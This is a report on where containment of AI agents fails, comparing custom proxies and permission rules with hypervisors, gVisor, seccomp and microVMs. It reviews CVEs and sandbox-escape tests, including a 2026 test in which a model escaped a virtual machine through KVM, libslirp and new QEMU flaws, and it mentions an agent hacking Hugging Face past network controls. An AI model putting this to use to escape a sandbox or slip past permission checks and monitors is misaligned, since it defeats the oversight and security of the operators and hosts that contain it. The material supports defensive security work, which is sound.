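# Where AI containment fails: custom integration code compared with hypervisors, kernels and syscall filters

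## The claim and the parts of a contained AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that passes the model's requests to a computer. This lets the model read files, run commands, install software and contact other machines, often for hours with nobody watching. Containment means limiting what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Operators want this because users sometimes ask for harmful things, models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, and outsiders can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Most containment tools are older than AI agents, including virtual machines, containers and filters on the requests a program can make to the operating system. Developers then write their own code to connect the agent to these tools and to the outside world.

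In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *How we contain Claude across products* that the hypervisor, the seccomp filter and the gVisor sandbox in its products "have been dependable". It said "the piece that failed" was a proxy it had written itself to restrict network traffic. The proxy let files out to an address on its approved list.

Anthropic draws the general lesson from this that the weakest layer is the one a company builds for itself. It argues that gVisor and seccomp have faced well-resourced attackers for far longer than AI agents have existed, so its reviewers focused on the newer pieces around them. It advises other developers to be wary of custom components because these have had less exposure to attack. Many organisations run the same hypervisor, many people attack it, and each repair reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a proxy that one team wrote for one product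 has no such history.

This is one company's report on its own products. Anthropic gives no figures for how often anyone attacked each layer, so "dependable" could mean that the hypervisor resisted serious attempts or that nobody made any. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use a similar division. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on protecting coding benchmarks from the agents being tested, assumes that containers and virtual machines enforce the boundaries their operators configure, but treats attacks on the benchmark software's own parts, including its network controls, as a real threat.

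### One command, step by step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer, and its public documentation is detailed enough for a reader to trace a single command. Suppose the model tries to run a project's test suite while fixing a bug, and the tests download a package from the internet.

The model produces only text, in this case a request to run a named command. Training and written instructions make some requests more likely than others, but they do not enforce anything. The agent program, an ordinary program with the developer's own access to the machine, reads the request and compares it with a list of permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. The program checks the rules that deny, then the rules that ask a person, then the rules that allow, and applies the first match, so a broad denial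 overrides a narrow permission.

These rules match the text of the command. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and strips some common wrappers before comparing them with the rules, but the same program in a different form can still get past a rule written against it. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". If a rule requires a person's approval, the developer sees a prompt, but this is a weak check, since Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. An automatic mode replaces the person with a second model, which by Anthropic's figures misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

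If the request passes, the agent program starts the tests inside a sandbox, using Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap, an equivalent tool for Linux. The operating system then enforces the sandbox's limits on the tests and every process they start. Anthropic says the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". By default the tests can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. They can read nearly the whole disk, including saved credentials, but cannot connect directly to the network.

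Anthropic ships this sandbox switched off, and if a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the command without the sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own file tools follow the permission rules instead, and various helper programs that Claude Code starts run with the developer's full access.

The tests open files and connections through system calls, or syscalls. A syscall is a request to the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel checks the limits attached to the process and grants or refuses the request. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the request goes to that machine's own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates that kernel from the real machine.

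The package download must also go through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs on the same computer outside the sandbox. The proxy is the only way out. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a private network with no connection to anything else, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the hostname the command requests against a list of approved domains. By default, it does not look inside encrypted traffic. Limiting which outside systems a contained program can contact is called egress control. Here the operating system ensures that traffic can leave only through the proxy, while Anthropic's code and whoever wrote the list determine where it can go from there.

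Anthropic's other products arrange the same parts differently. In claude.ai, its chat service, code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork. Two sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on that kernel, so such an agent could undo them.

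### Containers, syscall filters, gVisor and microVMs

Hypervisors, kernel features and sandbox facilities are isolation primitives, which are general-purpose mechanisms for separating programs. They differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an untrusted program can interact with. The Linux kernel accepts roughly 340 syscalls and has tens of millions of lines of code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A flaw in the code behind any syscall available to a program may let that program take over the machine.

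A container is a group of processes that the kernel separates from others. The kernel does this mainly with namespaces, which give each group its own view of files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a computer share one kernel, so a process in one container can attack the kernel that the others use, even though it cannot see their processes.

A syscall filter narrows that opening. Seccomp, the filter built into Linux, lets a developer attach a small program that checks each call's number and arguments and refuses unwanted calls. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks around 40 to 50 calls by default. The allowed calls still run in the host's kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

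gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of Linux in Go, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. The Sentry answers the program's calls itself. If a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and the host kernel takes no part. For work it cannot do alone, the Sentry uses a restricted set of about 70 host syscalls. To break out, gVisor's developers write, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common.

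A virtual machine goes further and gives the program its own complete kernel, with the processor hardware enforcing the separation. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few emulated devices. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designed Firecracker to be minimal, with no graphics and few legacy devices. Each emulated device is code on the host's side that the guest can probe, so having fewer devices leaves fewer places to attack.

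In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured these differences by running the same Python workload in five sandbox products and counting the distinct syscalls that reached the host. Three microVM products produced 8, 13 and 25, gVisor produced 41, and an ordinary container product produced 62. The order changed when they took 14 features that past kernel exploits and container escapes had relied on and checked which ones a program inside each sandbox could reach. It could reach 5 with gVisor, 11 with the plain container, and 12 with Arrakis, the microVM product that had produced the fewest distinct host syscalls. Reachable does not mean exploitable, and part of the Arrakis result came from a virtualisation device that the product left open to its guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore insist on separating the engine from the product, because a product can set up a sound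 isolation primitive badly.

### Where a fault can lie

Anthropic's contrast between custom code and established primitives suggests two bins, and a fair number of failures fit neither.

An agent with no internet access may still be able to reach a package mirror, a local copy of a public software library. The mirror needs internet access to fetch packages, so if it has a flaw, the agent may be able to reach the internet through it without breaking the sandbox. The mirror is neither the operator's own code nor an isolation mechanism. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the general case, in which an attacker who can reach an exploitable service does not need to break out of the container. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) makes a related distinction between a sandbox's boundary with its host and its boundary with the network. Under this distinction, the OpenAI agent that hacked the AI platform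 Hugging Face in 2026 got past the network-side controls.

Settings are another awkward case. A hypervisor that shares the user's entire home folder with its guest works as designed but protects very little. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them relies on a well-made policy, which leaves mistakes in writing the policy unaddressed. The most basic mistake is to run no sandbox at all. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in one. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the figure is only indicative.

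An agent can also cross the containment boundary while every part behaves normally. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes seven escapes involving coding agents. In most of them, the agent wrote a file into the project folder, as it was allowed to do, and a tool outside the sandbox, such as a code editor, later ran it, so the sandbox itself was not broken. Even Anthropic's failed proxy only partly fits the "custom code" category, since it passed traffic to a destination that the company had approved.

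Five locations cover these cases:

- Isolation primitive: a flaw in the hypervisor, kernel, container runtime, syscall filter or operating-system sandbox itself.
- Integration code: a flaw in what a developer wrote to join the agent to the isolation primitives and to the outside, such as the agent program, its command matching or its proxy. Engineers often call this glue.
- Boundary service: a flaw in ready-made software, such as a package mirror, that the agent can reach and that has wider access than the agent does.
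- Configuration: a wrong or over-generous setting of a component whose code works as designed.
- Trust handoff: the point at which a program outside the sandbox runs or obeys something written inside it.

A containment failure happens whenever an agent's actions reach beyond the boundary its operators intended, and it can begin in any of the five parts. A sandbox escape is a containment failure in which the agent, or someone steering it, used a flaw to cross that boundary.

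Other ways of sorting exist. Rashidi groups the research by underlying design defect:

- Agents cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
- Systems check an authorisation once and trust it from then on.
- Rules settle whether an action is allowed, but not whether anyone wants it now.
- Researchers test defences against attackers of their own invention.

That scheme helps explain why defences fall short, but it can't be used to test a claim about components, because the same defect may occur in a proxy, an editor or a container runtime.

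A real case counts under every component whose repair alone would have stopped the crossing. Suppose an agent breaks into a package mirror, finds a password with far more authority than the mirror needs, and uses it to get out. Either repairing the mirror or limiting the password's authority would have stopped the agent, so the case counts under both boundary service and configuration. The totals for the five locations can therefore exceed the number of cases. If two separate holes each let the agent out, closing only one would not have stopped it, so they count as two crossings with separate entries.

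"Repair" has to mean making a component do the job it already had. Some additional barrier would have stopped almost any failure, so if we counted missing barriers as faults, we would have to blame every layer for almost every failure.

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue of CVEs (public identifiers for individual disclosed vulnerabilities), already uses a similar test. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign identifiers should consider whether two problems can be fixed independently before counting them as two. If one memory error occurs only when another does, the pair counts as one vulnerability. The CVE Program counts flaws and the containment rule assigns crossings, but both depend on what a single repair would achieve.

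The same document shows why configuration faults are hard to count. An insecure default setting should normally receive a CVE, but a well-documented change away from the default by an authorised user should not. Vulnerability databases will therefore usually not record an operator's mistake, even if many agents escape through it.

### Three questions that the claim runs together

The claim that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself" could mean that most flaws turn up in integration code, that most real incidents begin there, or that a determined attacker would break through integration code first. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

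The number of flaws found in a layer depends partly on how hard people have looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published CVEs for libkrun, the engine beneath one of their microVM products, but they also found no academic study of it and no fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input) by its developers. They treat libkrun as unmeasured and leave it out of the ranking. The Linux kernel's long list of CVEs, by contrast, partly reflects how many people examine it.

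Where incidents begin depends on what agents and attackers try, and they have every reason to try the easiest route. If a proxy lets data through, nobody needs to break the hypervisor, so the absence of hypervisor breaches is poor evidence that it is strong. Fixing the proxy could shift the next attempt to a different component. Anthropic's own evidence on this question is also limited. Two of the cases it says it learned the most from were a phishing exercise staged by its own researcher and a flaw that a third party disclosed. In both, the data left through a permitted path.

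How well a component resists a determined attacker, one with the time and skill to find new flaws, is a separate question from where incidents are likely. *Who Grades the Agent?* shows how easily the two are confused. The paper trusts containers and virtual machines, while acknowledging that AI agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, because it assumes that defensive programmes will get such bugs patched. That trust seems reasonable as a guess about where a cheating agent will most probably start, but as a judgement of what a capable agent could break, it holds only if the bugs are patched before an agent can exploit them.

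Published research rarely compares the layers directly. Commey trusts the kernel and its sandbox and excludes escapes from them, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov measure those layers and exclude attacks on the control software around them. None of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey compared an isolation design with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. The comparison therefore has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes. Vulnerability databases mainly show where people find flaws, and incident reports mainly show where incidents begin. Prize contests and controlled break-out tests come closest to measuring what a determined attacker can do.

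## How hypervisors, container runtimes and syscall filters fail

Every sandbox puts some code between the agent's programs and the host machine's kernel. The flaws that let a program escape depend on what that code does. MicroVMs tend to fail in the code that imitates hardware, and gVisor can fail in its imitation of Linux. An ordinary container can fail anywhere in the Linux kernel, or in the container runtime, the program that sets it up.

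*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. Many AI agents therefore run in the class of sandbox that exposes the most of the host's kernel.

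### MicroVMs

A microVM on Linux depends on KVM and a virtual machine monitor, both of which run on the host. KVM is part of the host's kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the guest, which is the system inside the virtual machine. The monitor is an ordinary program, such as Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor, that emulates the guest's disk, network card and other devices. A guest program's system calls go to the guest's own kernel, so a bug in that kernel gives an attacker control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw in KVM, in the monitor, or in a helper program that serves the guest from outside the virtual machine.

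Huici, who runs a company that sells virtual machine technology, estimates in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* that a virtual machine's users have to trust about 250,000 lines of code and a container's users about 40 million. Huici describes the numbers as rough, and the smaller one covers only KVM. It leaves out the monitors and helper programs, which contained the microVM flaws described here.

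AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a typical flaw in device emulation, reported by Anthropic. Firecracker can connect a guest to its devices through an emulated PCI bus, a software version of the standard connector inside a PC. A guest with administrator rights could make the emulation code write outside its proper memory, which could crash Firecracker or possibly let the attacker run code on the host. Running code on the host would also require other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The PCI option is off by default, and AWS says the flaw affected none of its services.

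According to the release notes for *Firecracker v1.14.4*, the fix makes the optional PCI code enforce the order in which a device must start up, as Firecracker's older default code already did. The flaw affects only versions 1.13.0 and later, which suggests that Firecracker's longer history did little to protect recently added code.

Cloud Hypervisor had a more serious flaw, which its developers fixed in May 2026. Its virtual disk code could keep using memory after releasing it. In an advisory that Andronchik and Lokhmakov quote, the developers warned that an attacker could use this to escape fully from the guest to the host. This flaw did affect the default configuration. A member of the Qubes OS security team found it by manual audit.

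A flaw in KVM is already a flaw in the host's kernel, so a filter around the monitor does not help. None of the 2026 flaws described here was in KVM, but Arrakis, one of the five products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, made KVM easier to attack. Ordinary programs inside Arrakis could use virtualisation themselves, and so could probably start further virtual machines inside the first. This lets an attacker trigger more complicated operations in the host's KVM. The researchers confirmed with three read-only queries that the interface was live, but did not test it further.

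Helper programs are easy to overlook. Kata Containers, an open-source runtime that puts containers inside small virtual machines, uses a helper on the host to share files with the guest. Bombo (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-47243* that one version ran this helper with full administrator rights and with its sandbox and syscall filter switched off. An attacker who controlled the guest could reach the host through a flaw in how the helper handled file links. Version 3.31.0 fixed it.

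GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* records that researchers confirmed this escape with two monitors, QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, so the fault did not depend on either. It also lists a second 2026 escape through the same helper, in which Kata's default settings let whoever created a container pass extra options to the helper at launch. In both cases the failure was in the code joining the virtual machine to the host, not in the virtual machine itself. Anthropic described the same pattern in its own products, though here the joining code came from a shared open-source project.

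### gVisor

An attacker who takes over the Sentry, gVisor's substitute kernel, still faces a seccomp filter that limits which system calls the Sentry can make to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 permitted calls on their test machine, while gVisor's developers put the number at about 70.

They found three gVisor CVEs between May 2024 and May 2026, and classed none as an escape. Two came from weak random numbers in the Sentry's network code, which let outsiders infer information about the host. The third was a mistake in handling file privileges, and its effects stayed inside the sandbox. gVisor's only recorded escape was in 2018, when its seccomp filter permitted a call it should have refused, which let a sandboxed program rename files on the host.

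gVisor's imitation of Linux also has gaps. gVisor showed guest programs the host's total memory and hardware model because the Sentry did not yet substitute other values. Programs that need Linux features the Sentry lacks will not work. Anthropic says its security work before the launch of claude.ai, which runs code in gVisor, was mostly on network configuration, authentication between internal services, and orchestration (the software that starts and manages the containers).

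### Containers and their filters

A program in an ordinary container sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 Linux kernel CVEs in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five sandbox engines combined. The kernel project assigns CVEs very freely, so the gap in danger is smaller than these totals suggest, but an ordinary container still leaves the host more exposed than a sandbox engine does.

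A kernel flaw nicknamed Copy Fail shows how the damage from a kernel bug depends on the type of sandbox. The bug, which became public in spring 2026, was in an interface through which programs use the kernel's cryptography. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, a bug of this type directly threatens the host if the attacker is in a container but only the guest's kernel if the attacker is in a microVM, and gVisor mostly keeps such bugs out of reach. E2B, which sells sandboxes built on Firecracker, announced in its *Insights* on 30 April 2026 that Copy Fail did not affect its product. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Firecracker's use of microVMs.

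Syscall filters reduce a container's exposure, though they have limits even when they work correctly:

- A filter cannot help if the bug is in a call that ordinary programs need. Docker's default filter allows 361 named calls outright, counting variants for different processor types.
- Linux gains new calls over time. Some older filters did not cover a newer call for creating processes, and this left a way around their rules.
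- The product may switch the filter off. Daytona, the container product in the study, starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which disables Docker's default filter.

### Five sandbox products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed all five products on one physical server, fixed the software versions, and created each sandbox with its default settings. They examined six properties: how much of the host a sandbox exposes, what it reveals about the host, whether an operator can add further protections, the engine's CVE history, how quickly patches arrive, and how much fuzzing the engine gets. They assessed the first three mostly by running probes against live sandboxes, and the rest by reading public code, advisories and release records.

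The study takes its threat model from guidance by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It assumes that one operator runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an AI agent, on its own infrastructure. The study excludes attacks by one customer on another, side channels (leaks through, for example, processor timing), attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live exploitation of unpublished bugs. It also leaves network controls and the handling of secrets to later work, so it cannot compare the engines with the kind of component that failed at Anthropic. The researchers chose not to combine the six results into one score because operators care about different things.

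| Product and engine | Host calls the engine's filter allows | Attack features reachable, of 14 | Engine CVEs in two years (classed as escapes) | Public fuzzing of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, microVM) | Number unknown; filter on 32 of 33 threads | 12 | 2 (1) | 18 test programs, compiled but not run |
| E2B (Firecracker, microVM) | 55 | 7 | 2 (2) | None |
| microsandbox (libkrun, microVM) | No filter | 11 | 0 | None |
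| gVisor (its own engine) | 84 | 5 | 3 (0) | Continuous, with a public dashboard |
| Daytona (runc, container) | No filter | 11 | 4 (4) | Two narrow test programs |

The numbers for E2B and gVisor describe filters on the host-side program that runs the sandbox. These filters limit what an attacker can do after taking over that program, but they do not prevent the takeover. Firecracker had the tightest filter of the five, and its PCI code still had a memory error.

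The reachability column combines features reached in the host's kernel with features reached in a guest's kernel. In Daytona, a program that reaches one of the 14 features reaches it in the host's kernel. In a microVM, the program normally reaches it in the guest's kernel, which is much less dangerous, so Arrakis's 12 is not necessarily worse than Daytona's 11. The study attributes E2B's low count to Firecracker's filter of 55 calls. That seems doubtful, because the filter covers Firecracker's own requests to the host, not a guest program's requests to its guest kernel. The guest's configuration is a more likely cause.

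The escape counts are also open to dispute. One of Firecracker's two escapes was a flaw in its jailer, a companion program that adds a second barrier in case an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-1386*, the attacker must be a local user on the host with write access to the jailer's folders. A program inside the guest is not in that position, so this was not a sandbox escape in the usual sense. The other is the PCI flaw, which requires an option that is off by default. Firecracker's record therefore looks better than the table suggests, and with 11 CVEs in total, reclassifying even one changes the comparison noticeably.

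The classes differ most clearly in what they reveal about the host. Of 28 checks for host information, Daytona failed 10, gVisor 2, Arrakis 1, and the other two microVM products none. Daytona's leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks. Most of the leaks result from sharing a kernel, but Arrakis's came from a processor setting that an operator could change.

Products built on the same class of engine still differed a good deal. Among the microVM products, E2B ran Firecracker with a syscall filter on every thread, while microsandbox ran libkrun with none. Daytona's results partly reflect its own choices. The researchers looked at seven Linux protections that an operator might want to add, such as syscall filtering and process limits. The runc engine supports all seven, but Daytona's code prevents the operator from adding five, four of them because of privileged mode. A different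 product built on runc could have done much better. An operator who knows only that a sandbox "uses containers" or "uses Firecracker" is missing much of what determines its security.

The fuzzing results do not follow the classes either. gVisor had the most public testing, and no microVM engine had a continuous public fuzzer. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing program for the disk code that contained the May 2026 flaw, but their automated checks only compiled the program and did not run it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced five recent CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. Fuzzing may still be useful, since developers may fix the bugs it finds before anyone requests a CVE. AWS probably also fuzzes Firecracker privately, which would not be visible in public code.

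### Patch lag

For nearly every CVE in runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the developers released a fix on the day the flaw was announced. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until a fix is ready, so the matching dates don't show how long the developers took. gVisor's developers instead released the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws were public as CVEs, so anyone following gVisor's regular releases already had each fix by then.

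The products differed in how long they took to adopt the fixes. A product usually "pins" its engine, meaning it names one exact version to install. Arrakis pinned Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 in February 2025 and had not changed the version 471 days later, although Cloud Hypervisor had put out 12 releases in the meantime. Two of those releases fixed serious flaws. By the time of the study, the fix for a flaw that could expose host files had been available for about three months, and the fix for the disk flaw that could lead to an escape had been available for about a week. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date because its standard installation takes runc from Docker's current packages.

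The study reports that E2B's self-hosted version had kept the same Firecracker build for 399 days, since April 2025, but this appears to be wrong. The build is version 1.14.1, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) lists as one of the two releases that fixed the jailer flaw announced in January 2026. According to the study, Firecracker's fixes come out on the day of the announcement. Ecosyste.ms' *fc-versions* also dates E2B's repository of Firecracker builds to December 2025. E2B had therefore probably kept the build for about four months at most.

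The evidence does support a narrower finding, that E2B's default build still lacked the PCI fix 44 days after release. This could have exposed users only if E2B turns on the PCI option, and the study's only evidence of exposure is the version number. According to its public instructions, E2B moves some of its hosted customers to a new Firecracker version, then the rest, and only then changes the default in its public code. People who run E2B on their own machines therefore get the update last unless they choose a version themselves.

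An escape through an outdated version can count as a failure of both the isolation primitive and the configuration, because a case counts under every component whose repair alone would have prevented it. Suppose an agent escaped from Arrakis through the Cloud Hypervisor disk flaw a month after the fix came out. Either correct disk code or a newer version number in Arrakis's installer would have stopped the agent, so the escape counts under both. If the same escape had happened before the fix, it would count only under the isolation primitive, because there was no fixed version to install.

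The rule does not specify how long an integrator can reasonably take to apply a published fix. A week seems reasonable, but three months is harder to excuse, particularly since the fix also shows attackers where to look. It is also unclear who counts as "the integrator". Arrakis's developers chose the version of Cloud Hypervisor, but an operator who installs Arrakis may never learn that it includes Cloud Hypervisor.

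Old versions weaken the argument that a repair to an established component reaches everyone who uses it. Arrakis used the February 2025 version of a well-maintained hypervisor, so its hypervisor was only as secure as that version. This did not require anyone at Arrakis to write faulty code. It therefore fits Anthropic's narrow claim about custom code less well than a broader version, in which the weak point is whatever a developer is personally responsible for.

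### libkrun's empty record

libkrun, the engine under microsandbox, has no published CVEs, which at face value is the best record in the study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked hard for serious bugs. They consider it improbable that any program of this size has none, and add that libkrun's developers may have fixed some without requesting a CVE.

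libkrun and Firecracker are similar in size, at about 72,000 and 85,000 lines of code, and both have existed for more than five years. But Firecracker has roughly 16 times as many followers on the code-hosting site GitHub, which is a crude measure of how many people pay attention to it. Firecracker's own record was short until 2026, when two CVEs appeared within three months. If the researchers had done their comparison a year earlier, they could have reported that Firecracker had no recent CVEs either.

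The missing evidence also affects the other measurements. microsandbox gets a good mark for patching because it updates libkrun every one to three months, but because no flaws in libkrun have been published, nobody can say whether those updates fixed any. In the study's summary for operators, microsandbox fully meets the standard on three of four questions, more than any other product, though the researchers warn against reading this as a recommendation. microsandbox also adds no syscall filter around libkrun by default, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in the engine would face fewer obstacles than in E2B. An operator who chooses libkrun is relying on its design and its developers' care, without the record of attacks and repairs that is supposed to make established components trustworthy. None of this shows that libkrun is unsafe.

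### The runc flaws of November 2025

runc has the opposite kind of record. Docker and many other container systems use it to create containers, and its developers have published 16 CVEs over about 11 years. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class 13 of them as escapes.

When runc creates a container, it uses high privileges on the host to arrange the files the container will see, hide certain sensitive ones, and apply security labels that restrict the container's programs. Much of the danger is in /proc, a special folder through which programs can read the Linux kernel's state and change its settings. A container that can write to certain files there can take over the whole machine.

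In November 2025 Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three flaws that led to this result:

- CVE-2025-31133 was in the step that hides sensitive files.
- CVE-2025-52565 was in the step that sets up the container's console.
- CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect data that runc itself was writing, including the security labels.

The mistake was much the same each time. An attacker arranged for something else to be where runc looked for a particular file, and runc acted on the substitute. These are errors of logic and timing, not memory handling, so writing runc in Go, the language gVisor also uses, did not protect against them.

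The attacker needs some control over how a container starts, for example through an untrusted image or the build file that produces one. An agent that can act only inside one running container lacks that control, but an agent that can build its own images might have it.

AppArmor and SELinux are two widely used Linux systems for enforcing security labels. Docker's standard AppArmor profile blocks the first flaw but not the second, and SELinux's default policy should block the second but not the first. The third flaw lets an attacker bypass both systems, so a combined attack would defeat them. A user namespace, which makes the container's administrator an unprivileged user on the host, is a more dependable defence against the first two flaws. Running runc without administrator rights blocks most of what the third allows. None of the five products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study ran its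 host-side engine in a user namespace by default, and Daytona's privileged mode ruled one out.

runc's developers told vendors about the flaws on 16 October 2025 and released fixed versions on 5 November. The repair took more than 20 patches, which the developers did not divide up by flaw because the fixes overlapped. Patch titles that OSV, a vulnerability database, lists for the third flaw show the approach: runc now checks that a file is the one it expects and uses safer routines to open it. Sarai describes the changes as "quite deep".

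The size of the repair affected who received it. Docker included the fixed runc in its own packages. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, declined to add the fix to the standard runc package in its 24.04 release because it considered the change too intrusive, though it fixed a separately packaged version. Two operators running Ubuntu 24.04 could therefore both believe their runc was current when only one was protected. Huici writes that attackers were exploiting the third flaw by mid-2026, but identifies no incident.

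The third flaw gives the most reason to doubt that established code can be trusted because of its age. It is a more sophisticated variant of a flaw from 2019, for which, Sarai says, the developers had made only a "fairly limited" repair. They knew that an attack like the new one was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but were still working on a thorough fix when two other researchers independently found the flaw.

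runc was not alone in this. Sarai calls the mistakes "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and reports that two other container runtimes, crun and youki, had similar ones. A third, LXC, appeared to have some as well, but its developers already regard any container without a user namespace as insecure and do not treat such escapes as security bugs. When separate teams make the same error, the likely cause is the task they share, which is to prepare files with high privileges while an attacker may be able to change them. Kata's file-sharing helper and Firecracker's jailer do related work, and both had flaws in handling file links in 2026. These are mature, widely used projects, but the code that failed in them does much the same job as custom integration code, connecting a strong isolation mechanism to the files and programs around it.

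## Tests in which AI agents tried to break out

A published flaw shows that a sandbox can be escaped, but an agent still has to find and exploit the flaw. To test whether AI agents can do this, several teams in 2026 put agents in sandboxes and told them to get out. In one test, the agent escaped from a virtual machine through previously unreported flaws, which is the strongest evidence against relying on isolation primitives.

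### Three routes out of one virtual machine

The security company Trail of Bits ran that test in August 2026, with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the model as specialized for exploit development and advanced security research, and as better than OpenAI's general model at turning known flaws into working attacks.

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked the model to escape from a virtual machine and read a particular file on the host. It was the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg would normally use to contain an agent, and it used KVM with QEMU, a monitor that emulates much more hardware than Firecracker does.

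The agent program ran on the host and worked inside the virtual machine through a remote login. Dinaburg expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine, which would have stopped an agent running inside it. The agent could have cheated because it was already running on the host, but Dinaburg reasoned that a person could check the final exploit for that. Running on the host may also have helped the agent learn exactly which software the host used, which an agent confined to the virtual machine would have had less information about.

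| Route | Component that failed | Status of the flaws at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | KVM, in the host's kernel | Public for a few weeks, but Dinaburg had not yet updated the host | Host froze before the agent could read the file |
| libslirp | The library that gives the virtual machine its network connection | Two flaws, both fixed by libslirp's developers but still present in Debian 12's package | Escape |
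| New flaws | QEMU and the host's kernel | Three unknown, and one fixed upstream but missing from Debian's kernel | Escape |

Januscape is a 16-year-old flaw in KVM's memory management that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim made public in July 2026. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that it threatens hosts that let untrusted guests run their own virtual machines. Arrakis also let its guests do this. About an hour into the test, Dinaburg's host froze. According to the log, the agent had recognised the flaw, built an exploit and tried it.

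Dinaburg writes that no public exploit existed, but Linux Pro Magazine mentions a proof of concept from Kim, so the agent may have had something to start from. Dinaburg counts this as an escape and has no doubt that the exploit would have worked after more revision. It probably would have, but the agent never read the file this way, so the experiment demonstrated two escapes and one attempt that came close.

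Dinaburg then installed the newest kernel available for Debian 12, the previous stable release of a widely used version of Linux. He runs Debian 12 because it changes slowly and still gets security updates. Dinaburg had not known what libslirp was, but the agent found that Debian 12's libslirp package was out of date and combined two flaws that newer versions had fixed. One of the flaws had no CVE, so an operator who checked the host against a vulnerability database would have missed it.

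For the last attempt, Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and left out every QEMU feature the virtual machine did not need. The agent's first several approaches failed. It attacked the host's print server through a known flaw, but the host's AppArmor restrictions blocked the attack. It also noticed that Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws and tried to exploit those flaws, but the results were too unreliable.

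It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new bugs, and eventually combined four flaws into a reliable escape. QEMU's developers had received a report of the QEMU bug but had not fixed it when Dinaburg published. Debian's kernel lacked the fix for the one older flaw because nobody had recognised it as a security problem.

The agent worked for about 12 hours with little prompting. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when the agent froze it. Dinaburg concludes that "you can no longer assume a mere VM will contain" a sufficiently advanced agent.

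All three routes count as failures of the isolation primitive. Januscape also counts as a configuration fault, because an already available update would have fixed it. The libslirp case is harder to classify, because a fixed version existed but Dinaburg had installed every update Debian offered. If anyone made a configuration mistake, it was Debian's maintainers.

No integration code failed in any of the three, but this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim, because the test gave the agent no reason to attack any. The file was on the host, and the agent could already download code and research papers, so it had nothing to gain from breaking a network proxy. The experiment shows that a determined agent can break a widely used hypervisor, but it doesn't show that the hypervisor is easier to break than a proxy.

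### The same agent against Firecracker

Trail of Bits also tested the agent in a Firecracker microVM. According to Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, the agent could not escape, but it froze the whole host through bugs in the virtualisation code that Firecracker and QEMU share.

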